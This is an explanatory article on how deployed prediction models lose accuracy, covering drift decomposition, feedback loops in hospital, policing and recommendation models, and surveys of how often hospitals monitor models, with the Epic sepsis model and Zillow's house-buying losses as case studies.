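If the data feed is working correctly, a model's decline can come from a change in P(X), the mix of inputs, or in P(Y|X), the relation between inputs and outcomes. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a method for estimating how much of the decline comes from each. The method needs true outcomes from before and after the change, so it can explain a decline only once those outcomes are known.

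Call the old data P and the new data Q. Let R_P(x) be the model's average loss, for instance its error rate, on old cases with inputs x, and R_Q(x) the same for new cases. One can compare the two only for inputs that occur in both periods. The method therefore defines a shared mix of inputs, S, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both:

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The total change in loss then splits into three parts:

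E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The middle part measures the effect of concept drift, because only the relation changes while the mix stays fixed at S. The two outer parts together measure the effect of covariate shift, because the relation stays fixed in each while the mix changes, first from P to S and then from S to Q.

Suppose a model handles routine and complex cases. At release, 80% of cases are routine, and the model is wrong on 5% of routine cases and 15% of complex ones. A year later, only 20% of cases are routine, and the error rate on complex cases has risen to 25%. The formula for S weights the two groups equally, because 0.8 × 0.2 is the same as 0.2 × 0.8.

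| Share of routine cases | Error on routine, complex | Overall error | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (at release) | 5%, 15% | 7% | |
| 50% (shared mix) | 5%, 15% | 10% | 3 points, covariate shift |
| 50% (shared mix) | 5%, 25% | 15% | 5 points, concept drift |
| 20% (a year later) | 5%, 25% | 21% | 6 points, covariate shift |

Covariate shift accounts for 9 of the 14 points and concept drift for 5, but this split depends partly on a convention. The higher error on complex cases adds 2 points if one holds the mix at its level at release and 8 if one uses the later mix, because the two changes make each other worse. The shared mix is a compromise between these two ways of counting. Cai and colleagues found that other reasonable definitions of S led to similar conclusions in their experiments. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) describes a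 related method that economists have long used, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which dates from 1973 and splits disparities in the same two ways.

When a model has dozens of inputs, nobody can work out by hand the mix of cases that the old and new data share. Cai and colleagues train a second model to tell old cases from new ones and give the most weight to cases it can't confidently classify as either. Their method works only for losses that are averages over individual cases, so it can't directly split a fall in F1 or AUROC into its causes.

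Researchers tested the method on a model that used census data to predict whether a person had a job. The model was right about 70% of people in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. The method attributed 6.3 points of the drop to a change in P(Y|X), with a standard error of about 1 point, and 2.1 points to a change in the mix of inputs. The researchers had deliberately left education out of the inputs. People in Maryland are on average more educated, which affects whether they have a job, so the apparent change in P(Y|X) came from a population difference that the inputs did not record. When the researchers added education and trained a new model on West Virginia data alone, it was right about 70% of people in Maryland.

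This example compares two states, but the same thing can happen over time and is probably common. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes changes in P(Y|X) as common in tabular data (data kept in rows and columns, such as bank and hospital records) because important variables are missing.

Changing the features a model learns can also move the loss from one category to the other. Cai and colleagues trained two neural networks to classify land use in satellite images from before 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 onwards. The images changed in the same way for both networks, but this time the researchers applied the formula to the features each network had learned. An ordinary network lost 7.4 points, all of which the method attributed to a different mix of features. The other network, whose training was meant to make its features look alike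 in both periods, lost 7.0 points, and the method attributed 5.3 of those to a change in the relation between features and land use.

Apparent concept drift may only reflect something missing from the model's inputs. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk* (2026) proposes that lenders first test whether a different mix of borrowers explains a decline and then attribute the rest to concept drift. The rest would also include the effect of anything the lender doesn't record. Checking whether the decline is concentrated in particular groups may help. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a test that first searches for subgroups with large declines in performance and then for individual variables whose change would account for them.

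Sometimes nobody can tell from the data how much of a decline is covariate shift and how much is concept drift. Suppose that every case at release was routine, with an error rate of 5%, and every case now is complex, with an error rate of 25%. Nobody knows how the model would have done on complex cases at release. If it would have been wrong on 25% of them, the whole loss is covariate shift, and if it would have been wrong on 5%, the whole loss is concept drift. Cai and colleagues note that their formula isn't valid when the two periods have no inputs in common.

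If the periods overlap only slightly, the formula gives an answer, but the answer can be misleading. Suppose 20% of today's cases are still routine, with the same 5% error rate. The shared mix then contains only routine cases, and the formula attributes the full rise from 5% to 21% to covariate shift, even if complex cases have also become harder to predict. Hospitals had a similar problem in early 2020. If a model's inputs distinguished Covid-19 patients from other patients, there were no earlier outcomes to compare theirs with. If the inputs didn't distinguish them, the new disease would have looked like concept drift, because the same temperature and blood pressure now came with a different risk.

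## What happens when a model changes the outcomes it is judged by?

The changes described so far come from outside the model, but a model's predictions can also change outcomes, because people act on them. Those outcomes then enter the records that the operator uses to judge the model and train its replacement. This feedback loop can make a good model look bad or a harmful one look good.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

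Suppose a hospital model correctly predicts that 1,000 patients each have a 40% risk of septic shock, a life-threatening drop in blood pressure, if untreated. The hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk of at least 30%, and treatment halves the risk, so 200 patients go into shock instead of 400. An analyst sees that the model predicted twice as many cases as occurred and recalibrates it to predict 20% for similar patients. Those patients now fall below the threshold, so the hospital doesn't treat them, and their rate of shock rises back to 40%.

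| Round | Predicted risk | Treated? | Cases among 1,000 patients | What the analyst concludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 200 | Predictions are twice too high |
| 2 | 20% | No | 400 | Predictions are half what they should be |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 200 | Predictions are twice too high |

In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out that the models that prompt the most effective treatment may look the least accurate, because the treatment prevents the outcomes they predicted. They use septic shock as their example.

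Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated a model whose real predictive ability never changed. When its alerts raised the share of patients who received treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured true positive rate was about 40% too low and the measured positive predictive value about 65% too low, both in relative terms. An operator who relied on those figures might retrain or withdraw a model that was saving lives.

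If treatment prevents events only among flagged patients, that group's share of all events should fall. For the veterans' risk score, that share hardly changed, so prevention among high-risk veterans probably explains little of the fall in the score's positive predictive value.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

A prediction can also cause the harm it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients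 it would have helped most.

In an illustrative example with numbers that are not from the paper, 500 patients have slow-growing tumours and 500 have fast-growing ones. When all of them receive radiotherapy, 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survive six months, and the model's AUROC is 0.60. Without radiotherapy, survival in the fast group drops to 20%. Another 100 patients die, but someone monitoring the model sees its AUROC rise to 0.71, because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened.

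Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that a change in AUROC can mean harm or benefit, depending on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now.

| Treated under the model | Treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| High-risk patients | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Low-risk patients | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
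| Low-risk patients | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The table holds only in a simplified setting, with two groups of patients, an all-or-nothing treatment policy beforehand and no other change in the meantime. Few hospitals will meet those conditions, so the table can't serve as a practical test. But it does show that a stable or rising AUROC, which is usually read as a sign of safety, is not a reliable one.

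Calibration is more informative here. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 40% survival for the fast group but only 20% survived, so an analyst would see that something had changed. In the same simplified setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be well calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. But recalibrating the model, the usual response to poor calibration, would hide the harm. The prediction for the fast group would fall to 20% and match the outcomes, and the centre would go on withholding the treatment.

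Balcarcel and colleagues give an example of how this can get worse with each update. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients with a predicted survival of at least 10%. Its model predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and more of them die. A model retrained on those deaths predicts 0%. The hospital's records will never show it if the technology improves enough to save such patients.

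### Retraining in a hospital with several models

Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated these loops with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions at two US health systems, using models that predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, after it was put into use and retrained once. The comparison held the true positive rate at 90%, according to HealthDay, so the retrained model would have caught the same share of deaths but raised more false alarms.

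One model can also spoil the data for another. A mortality model created after a kidney model had been in use lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When the two ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* uses sepsis to explain how this happens. A model that helps doctors prevent sepsis also prevents some deaths. A later mortality model then learns from patients who looked as ill as those who used to die, but who survived because of the earlier warning.

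These losses are simulated, and their size depends on how readily doctors act on a warning and how well the treatment works. The wide ranges suggest that a hospital can't rely on a figure from another site. Vaid and colleagues recommend that developers simulate their updating strategy at each site before deploying a model there.

### Does repeated retraining settle down?

The septic shock model above swings between 40% and 20% indefinitely. Other feedback loops settle after a few updates. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of when each happens. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about.

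Write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from one fixed distribution. Here they come from D(θ), the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results when people act on the model with parameters θ. The function D is the distribution map. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a case z, then retraining means finding the best model for the data that the last one produced:

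θ_new = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z from D(θ_old)

A model is stable if this step returns the same model, which means it is the best available model for the data that its own use produces. A model is optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data that it would itself produce. Stable and optimal models can differ, as a coin example from the paper shows. A coin's chance of heads depends partly on a visible mark and partly on the prediction. For coins with the mark, the model predicts a chance of 1/2 + θ, while the true chance, with one choice of numbers, is 0.7 + 0.2θ.

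The stable model has θ = 0.25. It predicts a 75% chance of heads, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model has θ = 1/3. It predicts an 83% chance, and heads comes up only 77% of the time, but its average squared error is lower, at 0.183 against 0.188. Its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish learning, or fitting the world as it is, from steering, or moving the world to where prediction is easier. They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data such a model produces never contradict it, even if a better model exists.

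Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if three quantities are in the right proportion:

- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes. If the parameters move by a distance d, the distribution moves by at most εd.
- The smoothness β limits how strongly a change in the data can change the slope of the loss.
- The strong convexity γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point.

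Suppose two models differ by d. The data they produce differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the two loss curves differ by at most βεd. Each curve bends upwards at a rate of at least γ, so their lowest points, which are the two retrained models, are at most (εβ/γ)d apart. If ε is less than γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is below 1, and each round of retraining moves the model less than the last.

In the hospital example, β and γ are equal for squared error on a single predicted probability, so the sensitivity must be below 1. Suppose doctors treat a share of patients equal to the predicted risk. The observed risk is then 0.4 − 0.2 × the prediction, and the sensitivity is 0.2. Successive predictions are 40%, 32%, 33.6% and 33.3%, and the remaining error shrinks to a fifth of its size each time. Now suppose the share treated rises steadily from nobody at a predicted risk of 20% to everybody at 40%. The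 sensitivity is 1, and the predictions alternate between 40% and 20%, although 30% would be stable. With a strict threshold at 30%, a tiny change in the prediction can switch treatment on or off for everyone, and no prediction is stable.

Predictions can converge without becoming useful. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, give the example of a patient with a 50% risk of a blood clot if untreated and 10% if treated. If the strength of treatment depends on the score, the score might settle at 30%, which would prompt milder treatment than the patient needs and keep the risk at 30%, as predicted. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is achievable however predictions influence the data, but that the resulting predictions are often undesirable.

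The convergence theorem has limits too. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's conditions is missing, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the same conditions as the basis of most later work. A neural network's loss generally isn't strongly convex in its parameters, but *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) gives a version of the theorem that covers neural networks under a stronger assumption about the distribution map. Operators also rarely know how sensitive people are to their model, so they can't check in advance whether the conditions hold. The basic theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which leaves out every outside cause of drift.

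### Patrols and recorded crime

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where to send officers. Officers find crimes where they patrol, and those crimes go into the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop with an urn of balls in two colours, one colour for area A and the other for area B. Each day the police draw a ball, send an officer to the matching area and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

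If both areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the long-run share of patrols in A is equally likely to be anything between 0% and 100%. Chance in the early patrols determines that share, and later patrols never correct it because the police learn little about the area they seldom visit.

If an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, the urn model eventually sends every patrol to B. This happens because the difference between the areas affects both how often officers find crime and where they are sent next. When patrols are evenly split, 52.4% of the crimes they find are in B, which matches B's share of crime. Once 52.4% of patrols go to B, 54.8% of the crimes they find are there, and the share keeps climbing.

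This result concerns the very long run. An urn that started with ten balls of each colour would take about 37 years of daily patrols, on average, to reach a 60% share for B, according to a calculation that is not in the paper. Differences this small are unlikely to cause a runaway loop within the life of any software, although early luck could still skew the patrols.

The loop is faster when crime rates differ more. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn with estimates of drug use in the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, much as real systems drop old records. Splitting patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7% of them to the higher-crime area, but over 1,000 simulated days the urn moved towards sending all of them there.

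Including crimes that residents report weakens the effect considerably, because those records don't depend on patrols. If these reports and crimes that officers discover have equal weight, the paper's formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of patrols, only 3 percentage points above the right share. This assumes that people in both areas report crime at the true rate, whether or not they see police around, which Ensign and colleagues consider generous. They also ran an implementation of PredPol, a commercial system that Los Angeles police used, on simulated crimes. The split of patrols it suggested fluctuated widely between runs and did not settle on the right share, even with many reported crimes in the data.

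Their remedy is to ignore some of the crimes that officers find. If 90% of patrols go to A, the software ignores 90% of the crimes that officers find in A and 10% of those they find in B. The remaining records are then proportional to the crime rates, and in the simulations both the urn and PredPol moved to roughly the right split. The correction works without access to the software's internal workings, but it can't fix records that are biased for other reasons, such as officers being quicker to make arrests in one area. The model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, the records will show less crime where officers go, which would lead the software to send fewer patrols there.

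### Recommendations and generated data

Recommendation systems have a similar problem, because people can click only on what they see. If a model predicts that a visitor will like a video and puts it at the top of the page, the visitor is more likely to watch it. Suppose two videos are equally appealing, but 10% of visitors click on whichever is at the top of the page and 5% click on the one further down. A model trained on clicks alone will rate the top video twice as highly and keep it there. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe such recommendations as self-fulfilling and contrast them with traffic predictions, which can defeat themselves when drivers crowd onto a road predicted to be clear. These examples don't show how large the effect is. To measure it, a platform would have to place some videos at random and compare the clicks. Language model services that train on users' approval may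 face a related feedback loop.

The feedback is more direct when a model's output becomes the next model's training data. Two commentators on Vaid's study told ACP Internist that language models collapse when developers repeatedly train them on their own output. A simpler model shows how this can happen and why keeping the original data helps. Suppose each model learns only the mean and variance of 100 numbers, then generates 100 new numbers to train the next. Each time, the estimated variance shrinks by 1% on average, because a sample's numbers lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one. After 100 generations, only about 37% of the variance is left, and values far from the mean have almost disappeared.

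If each model instead trains on the original 100 numbers together with everything generated since, the average loss of variance stays below 2% however many generations follow. Each new batch is a smaller share of the training data, so it does less damage than the last. Language models are far more complicated, and this calculation can't show how much original text they would need. Keeping old data also preserves only what was in them, so an operator whose model faces concept drift has to find new data that the model hasn't influenced.

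### Ways to break the loop

The simplest remedy is to record who received a prediction and what staff did next. Vaid and colleagues recommend this, according to Mount Sinai. Without such records, an operator can't tell whether a model prevented events or predicted too many. But the records may not show whether a doctor acted because of the prediction or would have treated the patient anyway.

Ansari and colleagues warn that adding treatment to the model's inputs can widen the gap between predictions and outcomes. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so in ordinary records treatment often goes with bad outcomes, and the model may learn that treated patients are at higher risk. An operator also can't fix the problem simply by retraining on patients whom doctors left untreated, because doctors may have had good reasons that aren't in the records to think those patients were safe.

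Causal adjustment tries to estimate what would have happened without the model. Ansari and colleagues derive this correction for positive predictive value:

corrected value = observed value − (model's effect on the overall event rate) / (share of patients flagged)

Suppose the 1,000 patients in the septic shock example are the only ones flagged among 10,000, or a tenth of the total. The observed positive predictive value is 20%. Treatment lowers each flagged patient's risk by 20 percentage points, so the model lowers the overall event rate by 2 points. The corrected value is 0.20 − (−0.02 / 0.10) = 0.40, which matches the true figure.

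The answer's accuracy depends on the estimate of the treatment's effect. If the analyst believed that treatment lowered the risk by 10 points, the formula would give 30%. In simulations, the corrected measures closely followed the true ones. With real records, the method requires analysts to account for everything that influences both treatment and outcome, and they can't test whether they have done so. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes, one prediction per patient, and models that influence doctors only through alerts.

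Balcarcel and colleagues favour a related approach, in which the model estimates a patient's risk under each possible treatment. In the septic shock example, it would estimate a 40% risk without treatment and a 20% risk with it, and a good outcome after treatment would no longer count as an error. Such a model needs either data from randomised trials or the same untestable assumptions.

Randomly withholding the model from some people avoids most of those assumptions. If the hospital keeps computing the risk for everyone but hides it for 100 of the 1,000 patients, about 40 of those 100 will go into shock, compared with 180 of the other 900. The operator learns both that the predictions are right and that acting on them halves the risk. With only 100 patients, the 40% estimate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Withholding the model leads to about 20 cases of septic shock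 that treatment would have prevented, while recalibrating it by mistake would lead to 200.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculated the best size of such a group for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to the women at highest risk. In a population with 400,000 pregnancies between updates, the best size was 10,271 women, or 2.6%, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. The paper's rates imply very roughly 15 to 35 extra cases among the women without a score, compared with about 8,200 expected in the whole population. These figures come from published summaries and synthetic data, not from a programme in use. Under a common assumption about how accuracy improves with more data, the best size grows with the square root of the population, so four times as many pregnancies would need a group twice as large.

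Hospitals can also randomly assign whole wards or sites to use the model or not, which van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best way to test whether a model helps patients. This is more reliable than comparing outcomes before and after deployment, when other things may also have changed. It also stops doctors from applying what they learn from the scores to patients without one. But such trials can take years, and the model or the patients may have changed by the time the results arrive.

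The ethical objection is that some people go without help so that others can have a better model. Ansari and colleagues think this objection is stronger once a tool is part of standard care, because withholding it may then put patients at risk. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives spread the harm across the whole population by giving everyone a less accurate score. They accept that withholding a score is easier to justify for tooth decay than for a life-threatening illness, and that operators will have to accept less accurate scores where they may not withhold them from anyone.

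Both positions assume that the model helps. Often nobody knows whether it does, and Balcarcel and colleagues say there is little evidence that intensive care models improve patient outcomes. Until a trial shows a benefit, patients without the model may be losing nothing, and in a case like the radiotherapy example they would be better off. Withholding the model is therefore easiest to defend at the start, before staff depend on it and while its first version can still be compared with ordinary care.

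## Do operators notice when their systems get worse?

Randomly withholding a model, or correcting its accuracy figures for the effects of treatment, helps only if the operator is checking the model. Nobody knows what share of degradation operators catch, because the cases they miss go uncounted. Surveys instead measure how many operators say they check, and most US hospitals say they check at least some of their models. Yet hundreds of hospitals were using one sepsis model when an outside test found that it missed two thirds of cases.

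### How many hospitals say they check

The best figures come from an American Hospital Association survey of US hospitals. The survey is sent to chief executives, but is meant to be filled in by the person who knows most about the hospital's computer systems. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a US government brief by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), reports that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic health records in 2024. The table shows how many of those hospitals checked their models.

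| Check | All or most models | Some or a few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 2023 | 63% | 17% | not given |
| Accuracy, 2024 | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias, 2023 | 44% | 29% | not given |
| Bias, 2024 | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Monitoring after launch, 2024 | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Of the hospitals surveyed, 79% said they monitored at least some of their models and 18% didn't know, which leaves about 3% that said they monitored none. The 18% is high given that the question was meant for the person best placed to know. Part of the reason may be that 74% of hospitals made more than one group accountable for evaluating the models, most often a special AI committee or the heads of departments. Several groups may check more thoroughly than one, or each may assume that another is doing it.

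Some accounts understate how many hospitals test or monitor their models. In 2025 Healthcare Dive reported that 61% of hospitals with predictive models tested them for accuracy on their own data and only 44% tested them for bias. The figures came from a study by Paige Nong and colleagues, which used 2,425 hospitals' answers to the 2023 survey, according to the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*. But 44% is also the share that Chang and colleagues give for hospitals that tested all or most of their models for bias in 2023, and another 29% tested some. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review from October 2026, puts the share of hospitals that monitored their models in 2024 at 58.1%, but that appears to be the share that monitored all or most of them.

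Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) found in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* that 46.7% of hospitals did all three checks on most or all of their models. Another 32.6% did none of the three for most of their models. After launch, 53.3% of hospitals monitored most or all of their models. This is slightly below the government brief's 58%, probably because the study also counted hospitals whose models are not part of the records system.

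All of these numbers depend on what a hospital means by monitoring. Hospitals in the survey reported what proportion of their models they had evaluated, and they could have counted a model whether they compared it with patient outcomes every month or looked at a chart once. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, describe the usual practice as clinicians checking average figures by hand from time to time. They warn that harm may already have happened by the time anyone notices, and that an average can hide a decline in one group of patients. Their position paper argues for better methods, which gives them a reason to describe current practice as poor, but nothing in the survey contradicts their description.

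Only about half of hospitals answered the survey. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for differences in size, ownership and location, but they couldn't correct for hospitals that ignored the survey because they had nothing good to report. Healthcare Dive reported that hospitals with high profit margins, hospitals in larger groups and hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test their models locally. A small independent hospital that buys its model is therefore less likely to find out if the model fails there. Independent hospitals are also less likely to use predictive AI at all. In 2024, 37% of them did, compared with 86% of hospitals in larger groups.

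Hospitals have since quickly adopted generative AI, which writes text such as clinical notes. The share with a generative tool in their records system rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025, according to Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. Hospitals that monitored most of their predictive models were about as likely to adopt generative AI early as those that didn't. In 2024, the shares already using it were 40% and 39%.

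There is less data on other industries. For *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* (2024), Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues surveyed 188 practitioners in 25 countries and found that many models in production had no monitoring. Practitioners who did monitor their models mostly tracked inputs, outputs and the decisions that followed, none of which shows whether the predictions were right.

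### Where the 9% figure comes from

People arguing for better monitoring often use a much lower number. Dolin and colleagues, for example, write that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include a plan for surveillance after deployment, citing *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024).

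That review covered 692 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. It found that 9.0% of the approvals, about 62, contained a prospective study for surveillance after the device went on sale. A prospective study sets out in advance to collect new data, which is narrower than "a surveillance plan". The reviewers worked from the public summaries of the evidence behind each approval, according to *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, and did not investigate what manufacturers did afterwards.

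These summaries leave out a great deal. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined devices that the FDA cleared up to July 2023 and found that for most of them, neither the summary nor a journal article gave the design or timing of the study behind the clearance. The lack of a surveillance plan in a summary is therefore weak evidence that the manufacturer had none. Including a plan also doesn't prove that anyone carried it out.

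The 9% and the 79% can both be true, because the first is a share of documents that accompany devices and the second is a share of hospitals that say they monitor at least some of their models. The 9% also excludes the many prediction tools that hospitals use without FDA authorisation, including the sepsis model that became the best-known failure in this field.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018 and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63.

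Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It did better than chance, since alerts for a random 18% of patients would have caught about 18% of the cases, but only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. Doctors had also spotted most of the sepsis cases it caught. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 patients with an alert.

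Epic and the Michigan researchers got different results mainly because they used different labels. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so Epic's test could count it as correct for detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, objected that billing practices vary and that clinicians miss cases. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted.

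Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition. But a hospital that checked the model as Epic did might have got a similar score and concluded that the model was working well. A local test helps only if its label reflects what the hospital wants to know.

This case shows poor performance that went largely unnoticed, but not decline. Nobody had measured the model at Michigan earlier with the same label, so there is no earlier figure to compare. Later results don't suggest a steady decline either. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the original version again at four health systems, including Michigan, on patients from 2023 to 2025. Its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84. The definition of sepsis had changed between the two studies, so the figures are not strictly comparable,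 but a model that had been losing accuracy throughout would probably have done worse. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives an even wider range for earlier outside tests, from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83, so performance depended more on the hospital than on the year.

Other Epic models also score lower in outside tests than in the company's own. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined 22 studies with 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The average AUROC was 0.65 for the sepsis model, 0.70 for a model of unplanned readmissions and 0.79 for a model of sudden deterioration, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. All the averages were below Epic's figures, and three were below the whole range of uncertainty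 Epic had reported. The studies differed a lot in their patients and methods, so the averages are a poor guide to how well a model works at any one hospital. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first generation of models.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of the sepsis model, which hospitals tune on their own patients. Wong and colleagues found that it beat the first version at all four health systems, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with or above Epic's own 0.83 to 0.86. Even so, when each site set its threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60% also varied, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught well under 60% of its cases.

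Operators don't always fix the problems they find. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Michigan itself used the first version for live alerts until switching to the second in late 2024. Some of these organisations may have had good reasons to keep the first version, since it reached 0.84 at one site and replacing a model takes work. We can't tell from surveys of monitoring whether a hospital that checks its models also acts on the results.

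### A company that paid for its own errors

Zillow, the US property website, had much stronger reasons to notice. From 2018 it bought houses, made light repairs and resold them, so it had to forecast each house's price three to six months ahead. It learned the actual price as soon as the house sold, and it lost money itself if the forecast had been too high.

In November 2021 Zillow wrote $304 million off the value of its houses because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It announced it would close its house-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. Even in these favourable conditions, recognising the problem was expensive. Zillow had bought 9,680 houses in the previous quarter and sold 3,032, adding more than 6,600 to its stock.

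It is hard to say how much of this the model caused. Rich Barton, then the chief executive, blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices, which had swung more during the pandemic than the company thought possible. That would be a case of concept drift. But rivals such as Opendoor kept buying houses in the same market, so the swings can't be the whole explanation. Shareholders who sued Zillow alleged that managers had raised the algorithm's prices to win more sellers. If so, part of the loss came from a decision to grow quickly, and a perfect forecast would not have prevented that part.

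The way the business worked would also have made ordinary forecasting errors costly. Suppose a model's offers are 5% too high for half of all houses and 5% too low for the other half. A test on every house in the city would show an average error of zero and no sign of a problem. But owners who know what their house is worth will mostly accept the high offers and refuse the low ones, so the company ends up with overpriced houses. To detect this, it would have to test the model on the houses it bought.

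Operators may fail to act even when labels arrive quickly. Google Flu Trends overestimated flu levels for two years. Google had little to lose from those errors, while Zillow's errors appeared as losses in its accounts. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they are consistent with operators finding problems sooner when the errors harm them. When a hospital's system misses a sepsis case, most of the harm falls on the patient and very little on the developer.

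### Why so many operators don't monitor

Rao and colleagues wrote a report for the US standards agency that collects explanations from 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. The workshops brought together about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Five of the obstacles described in the report help explain the cases above.

Many operators have no agreed baseline. Workshop participants asked whether anyone had established how well a system performed at the start, and how far its performance should be allowed to fall before somebody steps in. Without both answers, an operator can collect figures every month and never have grounds to act on them. Epic's published AUROC was little use to Michigan as a baseline because it measured something else. Participants also complained that they often didn't know what to do once a monitor had found an anomaly.

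Late, costly or missing labels are another obstacle to noticing degradation. Rao and colleagues rely partly on the position paper by Dolin and colleagues, so the two sources are not fully independent. But the final labels for the breast-screening system took three years to arrive, which shows that the problem is real.

Monitoring also costs money, because it requires computing power, staff to review cases and experts who understand the models. It also has to run for a long time to catch some declines. Participants said such experts were hard to hire, and one complained that an organisation can take months to approve even a low-risk study of people using a system. The hospital surveys support this explanation, since richer hospitals do more local testing, although they may also differ from poorer ones in other ways.

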